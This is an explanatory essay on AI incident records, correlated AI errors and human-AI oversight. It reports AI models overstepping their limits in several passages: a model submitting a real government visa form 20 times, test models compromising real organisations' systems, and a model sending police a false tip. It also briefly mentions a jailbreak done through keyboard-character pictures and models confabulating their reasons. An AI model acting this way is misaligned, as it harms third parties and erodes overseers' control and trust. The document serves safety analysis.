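# Incident reporting and failure records for AI systems, and how AI failures differ from human error

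## What counts as an AI incident and why records are kept

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence system leads to harm, as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian or a hospital's software misses a tumour. Some definitions also include near misses. Companies, regulators and volunteers record these events for much the same reason that airlines and hospitals record theirs, so that people who were not there can learn what went wrong and prevent it from happening again. Their methods were developed around human error, but AI systems fail differently in ways that matter for those methods. Thousands of copies of one model can run at once, so a single fault can appear wherever the model is used. Its makers often cannot explain why it gave one answer rather than another. It can also keep repeating an error until someone changes the model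 or its surroundings.

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a case that does not fit the usual definitions well. It had given its model Claude a test that involved filling in a practice copy of the US government's application form for a non-immigrant visa. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) that there was one application in May and 19 in August. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

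Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is vaguer. It lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unwanted behaviour, omits the names of the organisations (partly at their request) and describes the real-world impact of all four as "minimal". White House officials used stronger language, referring to "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems and telling all AI developers that disclosing such incidents was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the officials named no penalty for failing to disclose them.

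Nobody was harmed, so a definition that requires harm excludes the case. The model did the same thing 20 times, so even people who agree that it was an incident can disagree about how many incidents to count. The public knows about the case because Anthropic found the applications and reported them, at a time when such reports were still voluntary under federal policy, at least in name. If another company had had the same failure but less interest in looking for it, the failure would not have appeared in any count.

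### Hazard, near miss and incident

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, near misses and incidents. A loose roof tile is a hazard, a source of possible harm. If it falls onto an empty pavement, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If it hits someone, that is an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose AI definitions many governments borrow, uses "hazard" somewhat more broadly. It defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, which can include near misses as well as sources of possible harm.

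The larger disagreement is over whether a near miss counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and researchers maintain, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The OECD requires that the system has led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm of one of four kinds: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment.

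The visa applications are at most a hazard under the OECD's wording. An editor could admit them under the database's wording, but would have to say which harm nearly happened. It might be a wrongly issued visa, though that is unlikely because the applications were incomplete. The loss of hours of officials' time is more plausible. Including near harm means someone has to judge what might have happened, and reasonable people will disagree. Requiring actual harm leaves less to judgement but excludes early warnings. Legislators have split over the same point. The EU's AI Act requires actual harm, while California's law also covers one kind of deception by a model that only raises the risk of harm.

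A third approach defines incidents without reference to harm. In October 2026 three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools such as a browser. Hoefer explains that a "control incident", the guidance's central term, occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise human oversight or the limits its operator set on the task. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies exclude cases in which an attacker steered the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. They also define a control near miss as an event that stopped short of a control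 incident but created a foreseeable risk of one.

The visa case looks like a control incident, as Hoefer says, and it fits this definition better than either of the others. But the definition is narrow. It excludes software that harms a patient by missing a tumour, because the software has not crossed a boundary or acted against instructions.

Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether recurrences of one failure make one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments. The State Department, for example, received 20 forms, in two separate months, from what may have been a single flaw. The right count is 20 for estimating how often the failure happens, but probably one for counting distinct causes. Both counts can be worked out from a record that stores each occurrence and links it to the others, but not reliably from a total alone.

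### From detection to fix

An event makes later systems safer only if people detect it, report it to those who can act, and store a record. They then have to investigate the cause, pass the lesson on to others who run similar systems, and fix the fault. Anthropic's experience in the summer of 2026 includes all of these steps. It began when OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, several of its models had got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic then went through more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organisations.

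AI incidents can be hard to detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search missed one. For speed, the company had relied on an AI agent, which passed over a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August, while assembling transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. In late September the company discovered the visa applications, which it regards as much less severe. A clean result from a search for break-ins therefore does not mean that nothing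 else happened.

Automated monitoring alone would still leave some incidents unreported. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They add that mature high-risk industries look for near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

A report informs people who can act on an incident, above all those it affected. Delays matter, and it helps to know at which stage they arose. In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected this in late September and that the police, who heard in early October, complained of a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a stricter reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an event would barely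 have shortened the delay.

Records preserve details that may answer questions nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic could find the January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. Investigators then look for the root cause, a condition whose removal would have prevented the event. In all four break-ins, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the open internet. An investigator who looked only at the model's conduct would have missed this shared cause. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and Anthropic said neither company had known about the connection. Anthropic also said that checking every route to the internet before a test and watching the logs during it would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

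Sharing the lesson lets others look for the same fault before it hurts someone, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure. The fix removes the cause, or at least the opportunity. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October disclosures. That should prevent more visa applications from those tests. But it does not change whatever in the model led it from a broken practice page to a live government website, and many of Anthropic's customers give Claude access to the web.

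Hoefer thinks the accumulated records are useful for much more than repairs. Testers learn which behaviours to test for, insurers learn which precautions reduce risk, and courts can tell a foreseeable failure from a new one. Companies hesitate to record failures because courts can use the records this way.

### Where the practice comes from

In 1947 the American psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analysed 460 accounts of "pilot error" and found that pilots had often mistaken one control for another. It took many accounts to show that the layout of the controls was at fault. Near misses were as useful as crashes for finding such faults, and far more common. American aviation has had a confidential scheme for collecting reports of them since 1976. In the 1970s the engineer Jeffrey Cooper and his colleagues at a Boston hospital did similar work in medicine, asking anaesthesia staff to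 describe errors that had harmed a patient or could have done.

AI had nothing comparable until McGregor began work in late 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database, according to his *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). He took aviation and nuclear power as his models. He argues that companies were repeating one another's mistakes because the field had no collective memory of them. He built the database first with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, and then through a dedicated organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Other collections followed, including the AIAAIC Repository, which Charlie Pownall started in 2019, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor in 2023.

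McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would keep their own collections and share them. Eight years later, he concedes that this has not happened in the way he wanted, and he blames liability. A plaintiff in a damages suit has to establish a harm, and the plaintiff's lawyers can demand to see any candid internal account of it. So companies collect complaints, bug reports and model flaws, and avoid the word "incident". Anthropic's disclosures are only a partial counterexample, because its models had reached other people's systems and some of those people might have noticed anyway. McGregor proposes the remedy aviation adopted, a culture that treats the first occurrence of a failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish.

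### Reason's vocabulary of human error

Investigators in aviation and medicine take much of their terminology from the British psychologist James Reason, who published *Human Error* in 1990. Reason began by distinguishing errors in carrying out a sound plan from errors in the plan itself.

A slip is a failure of execution caused by misplaced attention, as when someone making breakfast pours orange juice into their coffee. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as walking past the postbox with the letter still in one's pocket. In both cases the person meant to do the right thing. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the intention is wrong, as when someone takes antibiotics for a cold even though antibiotics don't work against viruses. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without any wish to cause harm, such as breaking the speed limit when late for work.

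All four terms describe the conduct of a person at the scene. Reason's other term, the latent condition, describes a weakness that designers, managers or rule-makers created earlier and that has no effect until it combines with someone's error. For example, two medicine bottles with nearly identical labels can stand side by side in a bathroom cabinet for years before anyone reaches for the wrong one. The unnoticed internet connection in Anthropic's tests easily fits this description. The model's own conduct is harder to classify, because slips, mistakes and violations differ in what the person intended.

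### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use this kind of theory to decide which differences between human and machine failure to look for, and to explain why they might exist, but not to measure how large they are. To measure them, researchers give people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions and compare the errors. These experiments can show whether both fail on the same cases and how often, at least on the tasks the researchers chose.

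An investigation of a single incident can establish how one failure happened, including details such as a setting that nobody checked, but not whether the failure was typical. Public databases cover many more incidents and show what sorts of harm have come to light, mostly through the press. They cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how much use of AI lies behind the cases. Compulsory records in a few sectors, such as those for self-driving cars, come closer to a rate where regulators or companies also publish the exposure, meaning the miles driven or the patients treated. Confidential reports describe near misses that the other sources mostly leave out, as told by people who would not have discussed them in public.

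## How the theory of human error applies to AI systems

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) use examples like the following to show how much practice societies have had at catching human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make more mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the correct limb before an operation and count the instruments after it. Copy editors check what reporters write, and appeal judges review what trial judges decide.

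Such safeguards depend on the assumption that people's errors cluster. People make more errors when they are tired or at the edge of their knowledge, and in the second case they will often admit to not knowing. Another assumption is that people differ, so a second reader has a decent chance of noticing what the first one missed. Investigators also assume that they can ask a person why they did something and get an answer that at least narrows the search for the cause.

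### Do AI mistakes cluster?

Schneier and Sanders, a security technologist and a data scientist, argue that AI breaks the first assumption. They focus mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which they say make mistakes at seemingly random times and across all subjects. In their view, a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and it will be equally confident whether it is right or wrong. They think this weirdness distinguishes AI error from human error more than the frequency or severity of the mistakes does.

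Later evidence goes against the claim that AI mistakes don't cluster. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between AI agents that use computers, grades each task on several separate checks. If the failures were independent, many attempts would fail one, two or three checks, but for 12 of the 15 models, attempts tended either to pass every check or to fail at least four. Differences in task difficulty explain some of this clustering. For the strongest models, though, it remained on easy and moderately difficult tasks after the researchers allowed for difficulty. Schneier and Sanders describe a similar pattern in people, in which someone who makes one calculus mistake usually makes others.

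Mistakes also cluster by subject. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on several sets of questions. The models excelled at science trivia and reading comprehension but got only 58.6% right on logic puzzles from the American law school entrance test. Michael and colleagues also note that models can do well at tasks people find hard and struggle with mundane ones, so a manager's experience of people is a poor guide to where a model will fail.

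The claim about confidence is partly right. Across all the questions, the models in that study reported 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident overall, but their confidence was higher when they were more accurate. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed the age at which someone would die and estimated how likely the guess was to be close. When "close" meant within a year, their average estimate was 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%.

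This confidence may reflect how hard a question looks more than what a particular model knows. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, compared differences in confidence among 20 leading models with differences in their performance. The relationship collapsed once they removed the questions on which all the models agreed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models gave one group of wrong answers almost no credence when a user had supplied them, but up to 60% when the answers were their own. Training may not solve the problem. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten models to do this and warn that the models may not learn to detect their confident errors. So Schneier and Sanders overstate their case, but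 a safeguard that relies on the system to signal uncertainty will miss many of the errors that most need catching.

Some of the odd ways AI systems fail resemble human error. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, and pollsters know they can change people's answers too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in a problem about cause and effect caused similar errors in people and models. Other weaknesses have no obvious human counterpart. For example, researchers got a model to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words as pictures made of keyboard characters.

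### Scale and the mathematics of shared errors

Schneier and Sanders don't discuss the assumption that different people make different mistakes. In a hospital with 50 radiologists, one may be careless about the edges of a scan and another may be less accurate on Mondays, but all 50 are unlikely to miss the same kind of tumour in the same week. If one model reads every scan instead, the same weaknesses affect every reading, so the hospital could miss fewer tumours on average but many more in its worst week.

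A formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a system makes N decisions, each with a probability p of failing. Let r be the correlation between any two failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if all the decisions succeed or fail together. The expected number of failures is Np, whatever the value of r. The variance measures how widely the actual number swings around that average. In a slightly rearranged form, the formula that Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2006), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, give for it is:

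Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

In 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 1%, the expected number of failures is 100. If the failures are independent, the variance is 99 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 10, so the count will fall between 80 and 120 about 19 times in 20. If the correlation r between the outcomes of any two decisions is 0.1, the variance is about 1,000 times larger and the standard deviation rises to about 315.

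That is three times the average. Since a count cannot fall below zero, most batches of 10,000 decisions must have few failures and a few batches must have very many. Hisakado and colleagues describe one way this can happen, in which all the decisions in a batch share an error rate that varies from batch to batch. With the numbers above, their model gives no failures in slightly more than half of the batches and more than 1,000 failures in about one batch in 40. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) derives the same pattern for false alerts. Correlation makes extreme totals more likely without changing the expected number.

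A hospital that audited one batch would therefore probably conclude that the model was close to perfect. A bigger batch wouldn't help much, because failures with a shared source don't average out the way independent failures do. At r = 0.1, a batch of 10,000 decisions gives about as much information on the long-run error rate as 10 independent decisions. The same problem can affect any failure rate calculated by dividing a count of failures by exposure. For example, a million miles on the same few roads in good weather may be much weaker evidence than a million miles on many roads in varied weather.

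Correlated errors also make second opinions less useful. If two readers each miss 1% of tumours independently, both will miss one tumour in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.1, both will miss about 11 in 10,000. If the second reader is a copy of the first and makes exactly the same errors, it will catch nothing the first missed.

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and people's errors are correlated too. Even a correlation of 0.001 would raise the standard deviation in the example from 10 to 33. So the argument from scale depends on how much more correlated AI systems' errors are than people's, which researchers have to measure.

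### Algorithmic monoculture

Computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one pathogen can destroy the harvest if every field contains the same crop. By analogy, a shared algorithm works well until conditions change, and then everyone who uses it fails at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure because the many failures share one source.

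Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do damage even in ordinary conditions. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and chance decides which firm goes first. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly general assumptions, however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though they would hire better people on average if both used their recruiters.

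This happens because the second firm gets the runner-up from the same list the first firm used. If the algorithm misjudges a candidate, it does so for both firms, whereas a second recruiter would judge the candidate independently. Each firm still prefers the algorithm, partly because it may get to choose first. The firm also ignores the harm to its rival, which has to choose from a weaker pool after a more accurate competitor has picked. A nearly perfect algorithm would remove the problem.

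A loss like this would probably never appear in an incident database, because neither firm sees anything that looks like a failure. The loss is visible only when the results are compared with what separate recruiters would have done.

Five years later, Raghavan co-wrote a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). It responds to the common worry that the same people will be rejected everywhere because every employer uses the same software. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of this pattern in 2022, which they called outcome homogenization. Hedden and Raghavan reply that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes which people end up without one, but not how many.

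Hedden and Raghavan add that human recruiters also share errors, since they tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with a foreign accent. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, separate algorithms beat a single ordinary one, but a shared algorithm that averaged the estimates of all the separate ones did best. They admit that building such a combination may not be practical. They also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reaches a similarly mild conclusion, that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

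The reply about fixed numbers of jobs is a good one for hiring, but it doesn't apply to most AI incidents, because nothing fixes the number of tumours that hospitals miss or pedestrians that cars hit. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, a candidate would have a better chance of being hired if the firms used different algorithms than if they all used the same one. Cancer screening is much closer to that case. A patient whose tumour one model misses would benefit from a different second reader, and no other patient would be worse off.

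### How far copies repeat a fault

Identical copies of a model can respond differently to the same request. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so a fault often causes a failure in some runs but not in others.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent these failures are. They ran models on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into bias and variance. On a multiple-choice question, a model that keeps choosing the same wrong option has high bias, while one whose choice changes between runs has high variance. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when the comparison was between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. This loosely resembles human fatigue, in that failures become more erratic on long tasks, although models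 do not get tired.

They tested models from 2025, and they expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, argues that the experiments do not establish this. Either way, the distinction between bias and variance is useful for incident records. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in different words and combining the answers, since a machine won't lose patience. That should help with errors that come from variance, but it will do little about a wrong answer that the model gives nearly every time.

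Many failures seem to be persistent, at least in programming. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) examined repeated attempts by coding agents to fix the same software problems. In all four of its data sets, differences between problems accounted for at least 71% of the variation in success, and differences between attempts at the same problem accounted for the rest. An agent that failed to fix a problem once would therefore usually fail again. The problems that were hard when the model worked through one software program were mostly hard when it worked through another, even though average success rates with the two programs differed by 14 percentage points across 7,102 shared problems.

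These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, because *Continue or Restart?* counts two failed attempts as alike even if the agent broke different things each time. Someone who reads the record of one failed run may therefore correctly expect another failure but be wrong about what it will look like.

Switching to another company's model may not provide an independent opinion either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that different language models made some of the same errors on particular questions, even errors that seemed idiosyncratic. Other experiments have measured how strongly models' errors correlate.

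### Asking the system why

Interviews don't always settle the cause of a human error. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000), an American report on patient safety, describes a heart operation in which a pump let a drug flow freely into the patient, who received an overdose but recovered. Two weeks later, a hospital committee tried to find out why. The anaesthetist was convinced that someone had inserted the tubing incorrectly. The nurse who had set up the pump felt that he had failed to check it. Staff had thrown the tubing away and the pump worked, so the committee could not determine what had happened. The report also warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a cause as obvious after learning the outcome.

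Still, the nurse and the anaesthetist were both there, and the committee could compare their accounts. A language model usually has no separate memory of an earlier run. When someone asks it why it acted as it did, it generates more text, often from a transcript of the event, and the reason it gives may have played no part in the act. Schneier and Sanders warn that models can confabulate, that is, give plausible but untrue explanations. Moran and Whiting's findings are another reason for caution, although they concern a model's knowledge of its abilities rather than its motives. Investigators have met this problem in real incidents.

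Unlike the hospital committee, investigators of AI failures have an activity log, which can preserve word for word everything a system received, produced and did. The log may not show why the system acted, but it establishes the order of events without relying on anyone's memory.

### Replaying and fixing a shared fault

If investigators have kept the exact version of an AI model, its settings and its inputs, they can closely recreate the conditions of a failure several hundred times and change one detail each time. For example, they can delete a sentence from the instructions and see whether the failure goes away. A committee investigating an error in an operating theatre cannot do this with a nurse. Rerunning the system tests a suspected cause directly, whatever explanation the model gives.

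When an AI system's output is partly random, investigators need many runs to check whether a fix worked. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 replays in a row will be clean even without a fix. It takes about 300 clean replays to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

Once a developer has a working fix, it can install the fix in every copy of the system it runs, which is a large advantage over correcting human error. A hospital that discovers a bad habit in one nurse has to find and retrain everyone else who has it, and some of them will slip back. If all the driverless cars in a fleet run the same software, they share its faults, but one update can remove a fault from the whole fleet. In a related argument about hiring, Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination might be easier to detect and eliminate when outcomes depend on one algorithm than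 when they emerge from many algorithms and the order in which firms hire.

The advantage has limits. Customers who run a model on their own computers keep the old version until they replace it. A change to a model can also create new faults elsewhere, and every updated copy will have them.

### Human error as a symptom

Many safety researchers would object to this comparison because they doubt that "human error" explains accidents. Sidney Dekker, one of the best known, calls it a symptom of deeper trouble in *The New View of Human Error*, a chapter of his handbook for investigators. In his view, errors follow systematically from people's tools, tasks and surroundings. He cites Fitts's accounts of "pilot error". In many of them, pilots had confused the flap handle with the landing gear handle, so a pilot who had just landed would pull up the wheels. Different people kept making the same mistake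 because their cockpits were similar. That too was a common-cause failure, and a manufacturer could remove it by changing the handles on every aircraft.

In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) also observes that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people, so the contrast between varied humans and identical machines is less sharp than it first appears. It may also matter less that investigators cannot ask a model for its reasons. Dekker and Siegenthaler want investigators to work out why an action made sense to the person at the time, which depends largely on what that person could see and was trying to do. A good log contains much of the equivalent information for an AI system.

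The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact unexpectedly, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies this theory to AI, arguing that as AI components become more complex and take on broader roles, operators understand the whole system less and such accidents become more common.

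Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI is not so alien that safety science must start again. They stress that an accident can happen even when every component works as intended. One example is a model that American health-care providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used the cost of each patient's past treatment to estimate how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients in the US for the same conditions, the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it.

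This objection is right about where investigators should look. The model's mistake in that case came from a human decision, just as the break-ins during Anthropic's tests depended on an internet connection that nobody had noticed. But the same research suggests that replacing people can remove a safeguard. Reason writes that the most reliable organisations, such as air traffic control centres and naval aircraft carriers, depend on people who adapt to changing events, and he counts this variability among their most important protections. If copies of one model had flown the aircraft that Fitts studied, they would have faced the same confusing handles, without an unusually careful pilot among them to check before pulling one.

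## Experiments that compare human and AI mistakes

A second reader of hospital scans is useful only if they miss different tumours from the first, and overall accuracy doesn't show whether they do. Researchers test whether people and models could check each other in this way by giving them the same kinds of questions and comparing their mistakes.

### Do people and models fail on different questions?

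Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 315 short puzzles that most adults should be able to solve, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Four people tried each puzzle with pen and paper, without a calculator, search engine or AI, and 80.3% of their answers were right. The researchers then dropped ambiguous puzzles and those that fewer than three of the four people had solved, and tested 18 current models on the remaining 136.

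People were least accurate on puzzles about mathematics and following rules (76%), followed by reasoning and language (77%), and most accurate on pictures (84%). The models' order was the reverse, from 98% on mathematics and rules down to 83% on pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People also made a mistake that most people associate with chatbots. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

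The percentages for people and models are not comparable, because the two groups faced different sets of puzzles and the researchers kept only puzzles that at least one of five models got wrong. Kelly and colleagues therefore compare only the order of the categories, and this selection may have affected even that. A word puzzle probably has to be long or fiddly for a 2026 model to get it wrong, which makes it hard for people too, whereas a model can fail on a photograph of overlapping keys that people find easy. Still, within the final set, human difficulty was a poor guide to model difficulty. The models got 89% right on the puzzles that all four people had solved and 93% on those that one person had missed.

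In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used questions closer to the work of supervising AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. They collected answers to 3,957 questions from 416 paid raters and two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. For each question, they took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. The human answers were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet's 65.3%.

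The people and Sonnet had similar scores but made different mistakes. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions and only Sonnet on 15.5%, while both were wrong on 22.0%. Errors had a correlation (φ) of 0.41 between people and a model, compared with 0.60 between the two models, so people were a more independent check on a model than another company's model was. People corrected relatively many of the model's errors about deception, but on bias and fairness the model was often right where people were wrong.

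### What a second checker catches

Suppose that two checkers are each wrong on a share p of cases. The share on which both are wrong is:

p² + φp(1 − p)

The p² term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlated errors. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI-written software, where a flaw survives if one model writes it and another fails to detect it. The table is based on an assumed error rate of 35% for each checker, close to the rates in Shi and colleagues' study.

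| Pair of checkers | φ | Both wrong | Share of the first checker's errors that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 12% | 65% |
| Model and people | 0.41 | 22% | 38% |
| Models from two companies | 0.60 | 26% | 26% |
| Identical copies | 1 | 35% | 0% |

In Shi and colleagues' counts, which match the middle rows, people and Sonnet were both wrong on 22.0% of questions, and the two models were both wrong on 25.1%. In 10,000 decisions, using people rather than a second model would prevent about 430 shared errors, but people would still miss more than half of what the first model missed.

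Correlation matters more as errors become rarer. If two readers each miss 1% of tumours and their errors are independent, both will miss about one tumour in 10,000. A φ of 0.41 would raise that to 42 in 10,000, and a φ of 0.60 would raise it to 60. These correlations come from much harder questions, though, and may be different for checkers who rarely err.

All of this assumes that people decide on an answer before they see the model's. Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification. In the other, Gemini broke the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Overall human accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. But on the questions that the model itself got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet and from 36.2%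 to 21.8% with Gemini. Judging by the table, people with AI help were a worse check on the model than a second model would have been.

Sonnet's list sometimes included the right answer but ranked a wrong one first. In these cases, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on one data set and 16% on another, even though they couldn't see which answer Sonnet had ranked first. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that the help caused the decline.

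Always choosing correctly between people's answers and Sonnet's could have reached 78.0% accuracy. The researchers tested rules for choosing between them based on how confident each was, in 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and type of help. Even when the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after the fact, the rules were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using only the more accurate of the two. This fits the evidence that models' confidence is a weak signal of their errors.

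### People trained alike also err together

Even people's mistakes are not independent of one another. Engineers ran into this problem when they had separate teams write the same program to make software safer. On the Airbus A310, for example, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. This works only if the programs rarely produce the same error at the same time.

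*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed together. The students had also named much the same parts of the problem as the hardest.

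Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. The agents did better than the students, with 27 of the 48 programs never failing. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

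Many of these failures came from one geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents made the same mistake, so switching suppliers was not a reliable way to avoid it. Geometry had also caused many of the students' joint failures, so people and AI went wrong in much the same place on this problem.

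Redundancy still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and used each group's majority answer. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times.

Kelly and colleagues' puzzles allow a rough estimate of how much mistakes overlap among people who did not study together. The 248 human mistakes clustered on certain puzzles, and the published counts imply a correlation (φ) of between 0.16 and 0.20 for any two people. At that level, two people who are each wrong on 35% of cases would both be wrong on 16% or 17% of them. The φ of 0.60 for two models is higher, which is consistent with worries about shared models, but the questions were so different that the size of the gap means little.

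### Do models share errors with one another?

When a question has more than two possible answers, two checkers that are both wrong may still disagree, which can alert someone to the error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a set of four-option questions answered by 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, answered by 349 models and made up mostly of ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

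Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these links. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked the applicants at random and independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to read real CVs, about 20% got none. Part of that difference is appropriate, because every firm should give a low rank to an applicant who doesn't suit the job.

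Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to remove a distortion from such comparisons. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so good models look alike merely because they are good. Their measure takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach, and divides by the most that could remain:

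(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of 0 means two models are no more alike than expected by chance. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model assigned to every option. More capable models made more similar mistakes by this measure too.

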